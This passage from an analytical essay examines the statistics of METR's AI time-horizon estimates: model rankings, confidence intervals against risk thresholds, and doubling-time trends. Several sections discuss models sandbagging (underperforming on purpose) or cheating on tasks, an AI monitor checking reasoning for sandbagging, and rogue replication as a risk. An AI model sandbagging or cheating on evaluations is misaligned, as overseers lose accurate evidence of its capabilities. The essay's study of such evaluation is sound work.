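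Under the same assumptions, METR would need about six times as many tasks for a 20% lead to be significant, and about 21 times as many for a 10% lead. METR has better uses for the money those tasks would cost, since few decisions depend on whether a model can handle tasks of 2 hours or of 2 hours 20 minutes.

A "longest yet" claim also covers only the models METR has measured. METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without an estimate.

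### The leader's estimate is probably too high

The model with the longest estimated horizon is usually both strong and lucky. If several models are about equally good, the top spot tends to go to the one whose strengths happened to match the task suite. Its estimate is therefore too high on average, even if METR's estimates are right on average across all models.

Suppose five models have the same true horizon, and each estimate has a margin of a factor of two. If the errors are independent, the leader's estimate will typically be about 50% too high and about 27% above the runner-up's. If the correlation *r* between errors is 0.8 for every pair of models, the leader's estimate will typically be about 20% too high and its lead about 11%. The bias is smaller when errors are correlated because the shared part of the error raises or lowers all five estimates together, which doesn't affect which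 model comes first.

An 11% lead is therefore what we should expect between the top two of five identical models, even when their errors are strongly correlated. An ordinary *p*-value for the leader against the runner-up will also be too small, because someone chose this pair after seeing the results. Cumming and Finch similarly warn that people who pick comparisons from a large number of possibilities can easily find small *p*-values produced by chance.

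The bias matters less when one model is far ahead, because that model would have come first even with average luck. When METR retested Opus 4.5 on TH1.1, its estimate was 11% higher than its record on TH1, although the bias would tend to make the second estimate lower. This is weak evidence against the bias, because one model can easily differ from the average and the two suites share many tasks.

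It would be fairer to test a record on tasks that weren't used to set it. METR could hold back some task families, use the rest to identify the leading model, and then compare that model with the runner-up on the families it held back. This would be hard to do for models like Opus 4.6 because METR has so few long tasks.

Until someone does such a test, a record estimate is better read as evidence about a group of models. The three models in the first example had estimates between 1 hour 32 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes. It is safer to say that the best models of mid-2025 had horizons of very roughly two hours on METR's suite than to say which had the longest.

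### Errors that do not cancel

Comparing two models on the same tasks cancels some errors that the published intervals don't account for. If the human times are all off by the same factor, such as the 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, both models' horizons are off by that factor too, so the error doesn't change their ratio.

Random noise in the human times cancels less well. If this noise mainly lengthens the horizons of the strongest models, as Barry's analysis suggests, it exaggerates Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5. Redrawing the same tasks for both models doesn't correct this, because the recorded human times stay the same.

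A model's strength on a few types of task doesn't cancel out in a comparison either. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40% without the public tasks. If Opus 4.5's changed by no more than 10%, as most models' did, Opus 4.6's horizon goes from more than double Opus 4.5's to between 1.2 and 1.9 times as long. The range is wide partly because the March correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A lead at the low end would be the sort that Kwa advises people to ignore.

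A paired bootstrap partly accounts for this. Redraws with few of the research problems on which Opus 4.6 improved most give a smaller ratio, which widens the ratio's interval. But if research problems are more common in the suite than in the work a reader cares about, the ratio will be too high for that reader in nearly every redraw.

Differences in how METR treats the two models' runs also affect the comparison. The rule for scoring runs with cheating changed GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon enormously, but it would hardly affect a model that rarely cheats. Which model ranks higher could therefore depend on the rule, and a narrow interval for the ratio of their horizons would not reflect this.

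Which model is better may also depend on task length. On TH1, Opus 4.5 had a much longer 50% horizon than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 289 minutes against 162, but a slightly shorter 80% horizon. The fitted curves cross at about 45 minutes, where both models have about a 75% chance of success. They favour GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on shorter tasks and Opus 4.5 on longer ones. The slopes are too uncertain to rely much on the crossing point. Still, Opus 4.5's longer 50% horizon is not a good reason to choose it for half-hour tasks.

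A clear lead isn't always a large one. Nguyen and Fithian found a nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where an AI with a 15-minute horizon has almost four times the horizon of one with a 4-minute horizon. But at every task length they plotted, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, the two AIs' chances of success differ much less than those of other pairs on METR's chart whose horizons differ by a similar factor.

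## When does an interval show that a model is below or above a risk threshold?

Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model whose 50% horizon exceeds a fixed number of hours. METR's 95% interval for a new model can lie entirely below that threshold, lie entirely above it, or contain it. The table applies two invented thresholds to three models.

| Model and suite | 95% interval | 2-hour threshold | 40-hour threshold |
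|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, TH1 | 1.1 to 4.7 h | inside the interval | model is below |
| Claude Opus 4.5, TH1.1 | 2.8 to 12.2 h | model is above | model is below |
| Claude Opus 4.6, TH1.1 | 5.3 to 66 h | model is above | inside the interval |

If the whole interval is below the threshold, that is good evidence that the model hasn't reached it, provided the method's assumptions hold. If the whole interval is above, that is good evidence that the model has crossed it. A threshold inside the interval supports neither conclusion. For example, the test found no good evidence that Opus 4.6 has a horizon above 40 hours, and none that its horizon is below 40 hours.

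A model whose true horizon is exactly at the threshold will get an estimate below it about half the time, so comparing the point estimate with the threshold isn't enough to show which side the model is on.

### Each conclusion depends on one limit

A reader can judge the claim that a model is safely below a 40-hour threshold from the upper limit of the interval alone. The claim is wrong only if the model's horizon is 40 hours or more, so it doesn't matter whether the horizon is 5 hours or 10. Likewise, only the lower limit matters for the claim that a model has crossed the threshold.

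A 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, so each limit by itself is a 97.5% limit. If an evaluator clears every model whose upper limit is below the threshold, a model exactly at the threshold has about a 2.5% chance of being cleared.

Errors that the interval leaves out can also affect the two claims differently. A model may look weaker than it is because it underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or because the agent software is unsuitable or tasks are broken. These problems can undermine a claim that the model is safely below a threshold, but they strengthen the case that it is above the threshold if it scores that high despite them. Undetected cheating and memorised tasks have the opposite effect because they make a model look stronger than it is. An evaluator therefore has to search for hidden ability before claiming that a model is below a threshold, and for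 cheating and memorisation before claiming that it is above.

ErnestScribbler considered a shared error in the human times that could raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. Even with an error that large, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 would still be below 40 hours, and Opus 4.6 would still be above 2 hours, but barely. Opus 4.5 would no longer be clearly above 2 hours, because the lower limit of its interval could drop to about 1.2 hours.

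### How long a model can stay in between

If every interval runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate, a model is clearly below a 40-hour threshold only when its estimate is under 20 hours, and clearly above it only when its estimate is over 80 hours. An estimate between 20 and 80 hours doesn't show which side of the threshold the model is on. That range covers two doublings, so the best models would take about 14 months to pass through it if horizons doubled every seven months, or 8 months if they doubled every four.

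With an interval as lopsided as Opus 4.6's, the unclear range would run from about 7 to 91 hours, or more than three and a half doublings. Evaluators who recommend safeguards only once the whole interval is above the threshold may therefore do so well after a model has crossed it.

The problem remains with TH2's longer tasks. If the interval around the 27-hour estimate that Kinniment and colleagues reported also extended by a factor of two each way, it would run from 13.5 to 54 hours and contain the 40-hour threshold.

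### Opus 4.6 and a 40-hour threshold

The published interval for Opus 4.6 gives only three numbers, 5.3, 12 and 66 hours, so how much of the uncertainty lies above 40 hours depends on the distribution we assume. A simple choice is a normal distribution for the logarithm of the horizon.

The first version treats the interval as symmetric on the log scale. Its limits are 3.92 standard errors apart, so one standard error is log(66/5.3) / 3.92, or 0.64. The threshold is log(40/12), or 1.20, above the estimate, which is 1.87 standard errors. About 3% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point.

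This version puts the upper limit at 42 hours instead of 66, which makes the upper side of the interval too short. The second version fits the upper side separately. One standard error is then log(66/12) / 1.96, or 0.87. The threshold is 1.38 standard errors above the estimate, and about 8% of the distribution lies above the threshold.

The second figure fits better here because the question is about the upper side. The data don't strongly support either figure, because TH1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours.

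We can read 3% or 8% as the probability that Opus 4.6's time horizon exceeded 40 hours only if we also assume a prior. The usual prior is that equal steps on the log scale are equally likely. This makes a horizon between 5 and 10 hours as plausible as one between 40 and 80, which few people who follow AI would have believed.

Two readers can see the same interval and correctly calculate different probabilities that the horizon exceeds 40 hours, because they started with different beliefs. Suppose that before seeing the result, one was 95% sure that the horizon was within a factor of three of 7 hours, and the other was just as sure that it was within a factor of three of 30 hours. If both combine their beliefs with the second version of the curve, the first ends up with a probability below 0.1% that the horizon exceeds 40 hours, and the second with about 12%.

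### The cost of each kind of error

Whether 8% is low enough depends on what happens if the decision is wrong. Let *q* be the probability that the model is above the threshold, *M* the cost of missing a dangerous model, and *D* the cost of delaying a safe one. Releasing the model has an expected cost of *q* × *M*, and delaying it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *D*. Release is the cheaper choice when

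*q* < *D* / (*D* + *M*)

The acceptable probability is 10% if missing a dangerous model is 9 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The next table gives the upper limit for Opus 4.6 at each probability. That limit would have to be below 40 hours to clear the model. The table uses the same two curves and assumes they can be read as probabilities.

| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a delay | Acceptable chance of a miss | Upper limit, symmetric curve | Upper limit, curve fitted to the upper side |
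|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 27 h | 37 h |
| 19 | 5% | 35 h | 50 h |
| 39 | 2.5% | 42 h | 66 h |
| 99 | 1% | 54 h | 91 h |

With the same information about the model, Opus 4.6 passes if we accept a 10% chance of error and fails if we accept only 2.5%. At 5%, the result depends on which curve we choose.

Using the usual 95% interval amounts to treating a miss as 39 times as bad as a delay, as in the third row. The 95% level is a convention in many fields, and METR didn't choose it by weighing misses against delays, so there is no reason to expect it to suit a decision about catastrophic risk. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error is far too lax if a miss could kill large numbers of people and a delay would cost a few weeks' revenue, but it may be needlessly strict if crossing the threshold only triggers another round of tests.

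Nobody can measure *M* precisely, and probabilities of 1% or less depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. The formula is still useful for checking whether a stated level of caution fits the harm people say they are worried about.

A developer can also test further, limit access or add safeguards while it is unclear whether a model has passed the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its threshold for "High" capability, but treated the model as High anyway and activated the safeguards. OpenAI acted because it could not rule out the danger, and a time-horizon policy could do the same by requiring safeguards as soon as the interval's upper limit passes the threshold.

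### When the suite gives only a lower bound

Results from a saturated suite can still show that a model has crossed a low threshold, but not that it is below a high one.

If the lower limit is 16 hours and the upper limit is meaningless, the model has crossed a 10-hour threshold, but we can't tell whether it has crossed a 40-hour one. We shouldn't take the lack of a meaningful upper limit as a sign of safety, or 16 hours as the model's likely horizon.

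A lower bound has to come from the lower limit of the interval. If METR estimates a horizon of 16 hours, the lower limit might be only 7 or 8 hours, so the estimate doesn't justify saying "at least 16 hours", even if the task suite is nearly saturated.

To establish an upper bound, evaluators need tasks that the model fails because they are too hard, not because they are broken. OpenAI's system card reports that METR identified at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never solved and was confident that those failures reflected real limits on its ability.

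When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it checked for saturation in another way, by constructing an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. The imaginary agent's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven tasks that seemed faulty. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, so the suite could still register a much stronger model. METR warned that the imaginary agent's score is biased upwards because it uses the luckiest agent's result on each task.

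### Thresholds that aren't in hours

METR and developers don't define the dangers they write about in terms of time horizons, so someone has to judge how long a horizon each danger would require before using one to assess risk. METR's two main concerns in its 2025 assessments were AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and "rogue replication", in which an AI acquires and keeps the resources to run itself outside human control.

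The risk threshold is uncertain too. If experts think a danger could begin anywhere between 40 and 200 hours, a model is safely below the threshold only if the upper limit of its confidence interval is under 40 hours, and clearly above it only if the lower limit is over 200 hours.

METR's August 2025 assessment of GPT-5 shows how to judge risk without an exact threshold. METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to be capable of rogue replication, or to strategically mislead researchers about its abilities and sabotage AI development. It thought these conclusions held "with some margin" and would probably still hold after another improvement as large as that from o3 to GPT-5.

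OpenAI's summary of that assessment gives GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 15 minutes, with an interval of 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. (METR's figures differ by a few minutes.) The summary calls the model's abilities "far from sufficient" for these risks but doesn't specify what horizon would be sufficient or mention using the interval's upper limit.

GPT-5's horizon is 1.5 times as long as o3's, which was 1 hour 30 minutes. Another increase of the same factor would raise GPT-5's upper limit to 6 hours 45 minutes. The interval therefore supports METR's conclusion, including the margin, if the dangers require a horizon longer than about seven hours. That seems a safe assumption for a tenfold speed-up of AI research, which would require an AI to do nearly all of the work.

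Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, could have made the whole interval too low. Without checks for it, the upper limit would have been much weaker evidence that GPT-5 was below the risk threshold. METR used an AI monitor to review the model's reasoning in 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging, although GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being in a test. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about how it had trained the model. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), those answers made METR more confident that the measurements were not misleading.

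METR wanted a margin because it tested GPT-5 late. If it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed, because stolen model weights and a developer's internal use of a model can both cause harm before release.

### The 20-hour bound for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR went further in its November report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The model's 50% interval was 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, but METR mainly wanted to know what OpenAI's models might be able to do over the following six months. It estimated an upper bound like this:

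1. Redraw the data many times, and in each redraw estimate both the model's horizon and the past growth rate of OpenAI's models.
2. Project that horizon forward at that rate, starting 60 days early in case OpenAI had already had an equally capable model internally.
3. For each future date, take the 97.5th percentile of the projections.

The result for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay under 20 hours. It described 20 hours as "still below what we consider necessary for a model to pose catastrophic risks" from the two dangers it was considering.

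METR's one-sided reasoning is sound. It compared an upper limit with the level of concern, accounted for growth after the test, and rounded the result up. It said that a time horizon of 20 hours is not yet dangerous, but did not specify where the danger begins.

METR based its argument for the 20-hour figure on the time needed to check AI-written code. Checking and correcting that code in detail probably takes more than 10% of the time a person would need to write it, at least in some areas. An engineer who had to do that checking would be less than ten times as fast, even if the AI's own work took no time. A tenfold speed-up therefore requires AI that needs very little checking, and METR didn't expect that from agents that would still fail at least half of all 20-hour tasks. It added that agents generally do worse in messy real-world settings than on its tasks.

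METR also tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an early version of the model on two software projects, each of which METR thought would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. All ten attempts failed. This is evidence at the length that matters, but from only two tasks. If an agent could always solve half of all such tasks and never the other half, it would fail both of two randomly chosen tasks about a quarter of the time.

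The starting estimate depends heavily on scoring, which is the weakest part of the argument. METR marked 14 runs as failures because the model had cheated. These were only about 4% of the runs on the longer tasks, but marking them as failures cut the upper limit from about 10 hours to 6. When METR counted the cheating runs as successes and removed the seven faulty tasks, the estimated horizon rose to 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval of 2 to 17.4 hours.

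METR thought this still seemed "far from concerning", and the interval supports that for the model itself, but the case is less clear for the six-month projection. If the growth rate stayed the same, starting from 5 hours 15 minutes instead of 2 hours 42 minutes would raise the April bound from 13 hours 25 minutes to about 26 hours, which is above the 20 hours METR had declared safe. This is an extreme case, because METR had good reasons not to count cheating as success. But if cheating did count, METR's conclusion would need a higher safe level or other evidence.

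METR had such evidence. Other benchmark scores showed only a mild improvement over GPT-5, and OpenAI gave assurances about its training methods and the pace of improvement. METR assumed these assurances were true without verifying them. OpenAI itself concluded that the model did not have High capability on AI self-improvement.

The bound applied only to OpenAI. In February 2026, METR initially estimated a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, already above the 13 hours 25 minutes projected for OpenAI in April. The corrected estimate, about 12 hours, is just below that projection. An industry-wide bound would have needed data from every leading developer.

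Even before that, the upper limit of the first interval for Opus 4.5 was above 20 hours, a month after METR had used 20 hours as a cautious bound for OpenAI. Thomas Kwa wrote in a January note for METR (2026) that "we mean those error bars", but METR discounted this upper limit as probably noise. The later retest supports that judgement, but when METR first published the estimate, it based the judgement on experience with the model and not on the interval.

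### Risk conclusions in 2026

By the time Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the interval was too wide to be much use as evidence. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's own tests of autonomy, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

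METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agrees with the conclusion but finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The lowest answer employees could give was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 49% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was nearly zero. Five employees first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic then contacted them to clarify what they meant.

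The survey had much the same flaw as a very wide interval, because its results were compatible with both a negligible risk and one that almost anybody would consider unacceptable.

METR based its own conclusion partly on its evaluation results, including time horizons, and partly on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. If full automation required an AI to handle month-long projects, or about 170 hours of work, the time horizon's upper limit of 66 hours would be well below the threshold. But that limit comes from extending a curve past the longest task in the suite. The evidence from public use is probably stronger, though Anthropic did not have it when it had to decide whether to release the model.

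METR's May estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which came with the 16-hour warning, was even harder to use. An estimate above 16 hours can't show that a model is below a 40-hour threshold, and it shows that the model is above 16 hours only if the interval's lower limit is also above 16 hours.

METR also tested an earlier version of the model than the one Anthropic launched. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* dates METR's version to February or March and the launch version to 7 April. The UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two on some cybersecurity tests. If later training only made the model stronger, a lower bound for the early version also holds for the launch version, but an upper bound does not carry over. The post had used a general capability score to predict a horizon of 40.3 hours for the launch version, which is too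 close to 40 hours to show which side of a 40-hour threshold the model is on.

Anthropic's tests included three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours, and Mythos Preview completed two of them. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* infers that the model's 50% horizon probably exceeds 40 hours. Three tasks are very weak evidence for this, though it may be right. With two successes out of three, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 9% to 99%. An agent with a true success rate of exactly 50% would complete at least two of three such tasks half the time.

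In June, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework and would not enable fully automated AI research. The interval can't support this conclusion on its own, because its upper limit depends heavily on the rule for scoring cheating. METR therefore relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

Developers can also argue by comparing a model with one they have already assessed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes it as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. The card also concludes that Opus 5 does not cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A comparison can be more precise than either model's horizon estimate because errors common to both estimates partly cancel. But if Anthropic was wrong about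 Fable 5, even a perfect comparison would repeat the mistake for Opus 5.

METR now proposes assessing the danger of accelerating AI research more directly, by working with developers to analyse how much AI automation is speeding up their internal progress (*Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*). This would avoid converting a number of hours into a level of danger, but it would depend on developers sharing information that outsiders can't get from a public model.

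## Why can the trend be more certain than the points on it?

METR's interval for the horizon of Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, but its interval for the pace of progress is much narrower. In a revised version of the original paper, which adds OpenAI's o3, Kwa and colleagues estimated that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled every 207 days since 2019. The 95% interval was 166 to 240 days, which is within about 20% of the estimate.

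To get a doubling time, METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the models' horizons as a function of release date. With base-2 logarithms, one unit is one doubling, so the slope is the number of doublings per year. A doubling time of 207 days corresponds to a slope of about 1.76.

### What a twofold error does to the line

GPT-2, an OpenAI model from February 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds. o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes in the revised paper. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or 11.7 doublings in 2,253 days, so the doubling time from these two models alone is 193 days. If o3's true horizon was half the estimate, the doubling time was 211 days, because there were only 10.7 doublings. If it was twice the estimate, the doubling time was 178 days. An error of a factor of two in o3's horizon therefore changes the doubling time by less than 10%. Using the 92 minutes from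 METR's chart for o3 instead of 110 changes it by only four days.

With more models, an error in any one of them affects the slope of the line even less. If twelve models are spaced evenly over the same period, a twofold error in the last one changes the doubling time by about 4%. The same error in a model near the middle has almost no effect on the doubling time, because it shifts the line up or down with little change to its slope.

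METR had few models from the early years, so each of them has more influence than in this example. Even so, Kwa wrote in the January note for METR that it doesn't matter whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds, because the slope is much the same. With twelve evenly spaced models, that sixfold difference would change the doubling time by about 10%.

Kwa also explained that the slope of the long-run trend and the date it would reach one month, or 167 working hours, mattered most in the original work, and the exact horizon of any particular model mattered less. The team did only as much work as it needed for a sufficiently robust result, because writing tasks and timing people were both very expensive. An interval of a factor of two either way was precise enough to measure growth of several thousandfold, but not to rank models with similar horizons.

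### Errors that all the models share

Suppose every horizon is too long by the same factor, perhaps because the people METR timed were slow. On the logarithmic scale, the error adds the same amount to every point. The line moves up, but its slope and the doubling time stay the same.

ErnestScribbler found this pattern when reanalysing METR's data and treating the human task times as uncertain. A shared error moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

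A shared error does change the date at which models reach a given horizon. An error by a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts the date by about eight months at the long-run pace. Even a tenfold error would shift it by just under two years.

Error from the choice of tasks is also partly shared across models, which is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon. They found that models tend to complete the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between models.

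Luck in the choice of tasks is probably shared most by models of similar ability. GPT-2's horizon depends mainly on tasks of a few seconds, and o3's mainly on tasks of about an hour. If METR happened to write easy hour-long tasks, o3's horizon would look longer but GPT-2's wouldn't. The slope between those two is still fairly reliable, but only because they are almost twelve doublings apart.

### Why a single year is different

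At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon doubles only 3.3 times in a year. If the last model's true horizon is twice the estimate, there were 4.3 doublings, and if it is half the estimate, there were 2.3. The table shows how such an error in the last model's estimate alone affects the doubling time.

| Models behind the line | True doubling time if the last estimate is off by a factor of two |
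|---|---|
| One year, first and last model only | 2.8 to 5.1 months |
| One year, five evenly spaced models | 2.9 to 4.7 months |
| One year, twelve evenly spaced models | 3.2 to 4.1 months |
| Six years at a 7-month pace, twelve evenly spaced models | 6.7 to 7.3 months |

Adding models makes the estimated pace more certain, but the pace is still much less certain with twelve models from one year than with twelve spread over six years. In practice, METR is also least certain about the time horizon of the latest model.

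People began estimating the pace over short periods well before the best models became too capable for the suite to measure well. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. At 135 days per doubling, the horizon would double only 1.6 times between 1 January and GPT-5's release in early August. The same calculation gives a doubling time of nearly a year if GPT-5's true horizon was half the estimate, and less than three months if it was twice the estimate.

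Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their own trend for 2024 and 2025, because it came from only seven leading models.

### Old and new estimates

The TH1.1 intervals below come from METR's January release, as quoted in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which uses them to model how AI might speed up AI research. The last column converts each doubling time into growth per year.

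| Period | Suite | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | TH1 | 207 days | 166 to 240 days | 3.4 times |
| 2019 to 2025 | TH1.1 | 196 days | 162 to 223 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days | 6.9 times |

The choice of period affects the estimated trend most. On the same task suite, starting the trend line in 2023 instead of 2019 shortens the doubling time by a third.

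The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. For the period since 2023, TH1 gave a doubling time of 165 days, while TH1.1 gives 131 days, about a fifth shorter. Opus 4.5 was the leading model on both suites, so the drop comes mainly from the new tasks and test software, not from new models. About a third of the tasks in TH1.1 were new.

The two suites share most of their tasks, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 1,707 runs that appear in both. If the shared tasks misrepresent recent progress, both trends will contain that error.

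In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days), or roughly tenfold growth per year. The drop from 131 to 110 days does not establish a speed-up, because the new estimate is inside the January interval of 107 to 161 days and both the models and the tasks had changed. Separating those two effects requires fitting the same models on the old and new suites, as the comparison of 165 and 131 days nearly does. TH1.1 is poorly suited to this, though, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

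METR also calculated the January figures before it removed the accidental penalty on steep curves. Barry notes in the analysis for METR that this correction affected recent models more than earlier ones, so it changes the slope of the trend line. It cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling, which is negligible over six years. But if the doubling time were 3.6 months, calculated from only the first and last models in a one-year period, a 20% cut to the last model alone would lengthen it to 4 months.

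Trend intervals in different papers can also describe different uncertainties. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, resamples the models 10,000 times and reports the middle 90% of the resulting trends. It says its bands reflect variation across the selected models and leave out the uncertainty in METR's tasks. If the whole suite exaggerated recent progress, resampling the models would not reveal it. The paper also drops models with estimated horizons above 16 hours. This is reasonable given METR's warning, but it can bias the slope downwards because a model whose true horizon is near the cut-off stays in if its estimate is too low and drops out if it is too high.

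### Errors that grow with task length

Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, raised a more serious problem. Most of the longer tasks have no timings from successful human attempts, so METR relies on estimates of how long they take people. If those estimates are systematically too high or too low, METR could misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. In the discussion of Moss's post, Barry said that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had human timings.

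Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 show how large the effect could be. In the nine months between their releases, the best horizon on TH1 rose from 56 minutes to 289, which is 2.4 doublings, or one every 115 days. If METR's human times are right for one-hour tasks but twice as long as they should be for tasks of several hours, Opus 4.5's true horizon is about 145 minutes and the doubling time is 200 days, almost exactly the long-run pace. Errors in the human times would then explain the whole acceleration between these two models. If the times for long tasks were instead half as long as they should be, the doubling time would be 81 days.

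The same error barely affects the long trend. From GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, it changes the doubling time from 189 days to 205. In reply to worries about the human times, Kwa similarly argued that even an error that grows with task length can't change the long-run doubling time much, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000. Kwa accepted that Cunningham's point about 2025 was a separate matter.

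An error of this kind seems to have affected another benchmark. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from open-source projects, and got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own suite. The task times in SWE-bench Verified are estimates of how long an engineer would need after spending a few hours getting to know the code. For the easiest problems, these estimates fall especially far short of the time METR's contractors needed. This makes the weaker models' horizons too short, so growth looks faster than it was.

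The known errors in METR's suite can bias the trend in different directions. Random noise in the human times probably exaggerates recent growth. If stronger engineers attempted the harder tasks, that would make recent growth look too slow. This second bias is untested, and it is the one ErnestScribbler thought could change the doubling time.

The small number of tasks adds ordinary sampling error. For most of 2025, the best models' time horizons were moving through the one-to-four-hour range, where shash42 counted only 14 tasks in the original data.

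Benchmarks that don't use human times avoid Cunningham's objection. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared METR's horizons with three other measures, using data from 2023 onward. METR's horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks and Epoch AI's general capability index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Mistimed tasks can't explain the acceleration in the two indexes, because neither converts ability into hours of human work.

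The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. It may have missed one because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It also allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, and the acceleration may be smaller in other fields.

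### Is the line straight?

A single doubling time describes the whole period only if growth was exponential, meaning the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Moss's reanalysis with an item-response model gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a range of 3.7 to 5.1. This agrees well with METR's 131 days (about 4.3 months), but both estimates assume a straight line.

Moss then tried three other shapes on the TH1.1 data, two that speed up over time and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, with the same average squared error in their predictions of success, but their forecasts differed widely. The curve that levels off almost never reached a horizon of one month, while the other three all eventually reached it.

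Kwa replied that the data go back to GPT-2 and that some of these shapes looked unlikely to fit the earlier years. Kwa guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating curve would fit best over the whole range. Moss refitted all four to the combined data from both suites and still found little difference between them, although none of the smooth curves fit a bend in the early data well.

METR prefers the exponential because it fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than steady growth in hours did, and also better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and because small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. That instability is compatible with Moss's result, since data that can't locate a ceiling also can't rule out one that is still far away.

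Epoch AI tested eight curves by fitting each to the earlier data and predicting the following months. The best was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Across the three measures that accelerated, reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also did well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

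METR's success curve converts models' results into hours, but it cannot make those results improve at a regular pace. shash42 is more sceptical, and argued that steady growth follows almost automatically from the assumed curve after recovering a similar trend using only each model's overall success rate and the lengths of the tasks. But Nguyen and Fithian note that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons. They call the exponential growth entirely empirical and do not challenge it.

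The nearly flat stretch found between 2 and 30 minutes complicates the trend's meaning, because a model needs less improvement to double its horizon there than elsewhere. GPT-4, near the start of the trend since 2023, had a horizon of about 4 or 5 minutes. The line from 2023 therefore begins in the range where horizons depend most on the method, and the first models on a line affect its slope as much as the last ones do.

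### Which claims about the trend hold up?

We can be very confident that horizons on METR's tasks have doubled at least once a year since 2019. For the true doubling time from GPT-2 to o3 to be a year, the estimated ratio between their horizons would have to be about 45 times too high. No known error is close to that large.

Good evidence also suggests that growth has been faster since 2023 than before. On TH1.1, the confidence interval for the recent doubling time ends at 161 days, while the interval for the full period begins at 162, even though the full period includes the recent models. Epoch AI's two indexes also suggest an acceleration, and they don't rely on how long tasks take humans. The size of the acceleration is less certain because estimates of it depend on the long tasks that worried Cunningham.

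A year of data is too little to establish a small change in the recent pace. Doubling times of 3.6 and 4.3 months produce horizons that differ by a factor of only 1.5 after one year, which is less than the usual margin of error for a single model. After two years the factor is 2.1. Until then, a reader can say that the recent doubling time is probably around three to five months on METR's tasks, but not that it has just fallen from 4.3 months to 3.6.

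One new model's estimate isn't enough to show that the trend has broken. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the TH1.1 pace since 2023. In January, Cotra predicted that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, but in March thought this was much too low. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was a good reason to reconsider, but its interval was also compatible with a model close to the earlier trend.

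Even a precisely measured growth rate gives imprecise forecasts, because the effect of an error in the slope grows with every year of extrapolation. After four more years of steady growth, doubling times of 166 and 240 days, the limits of the original interval, lead to horizons that differ by a factor of 6.6.

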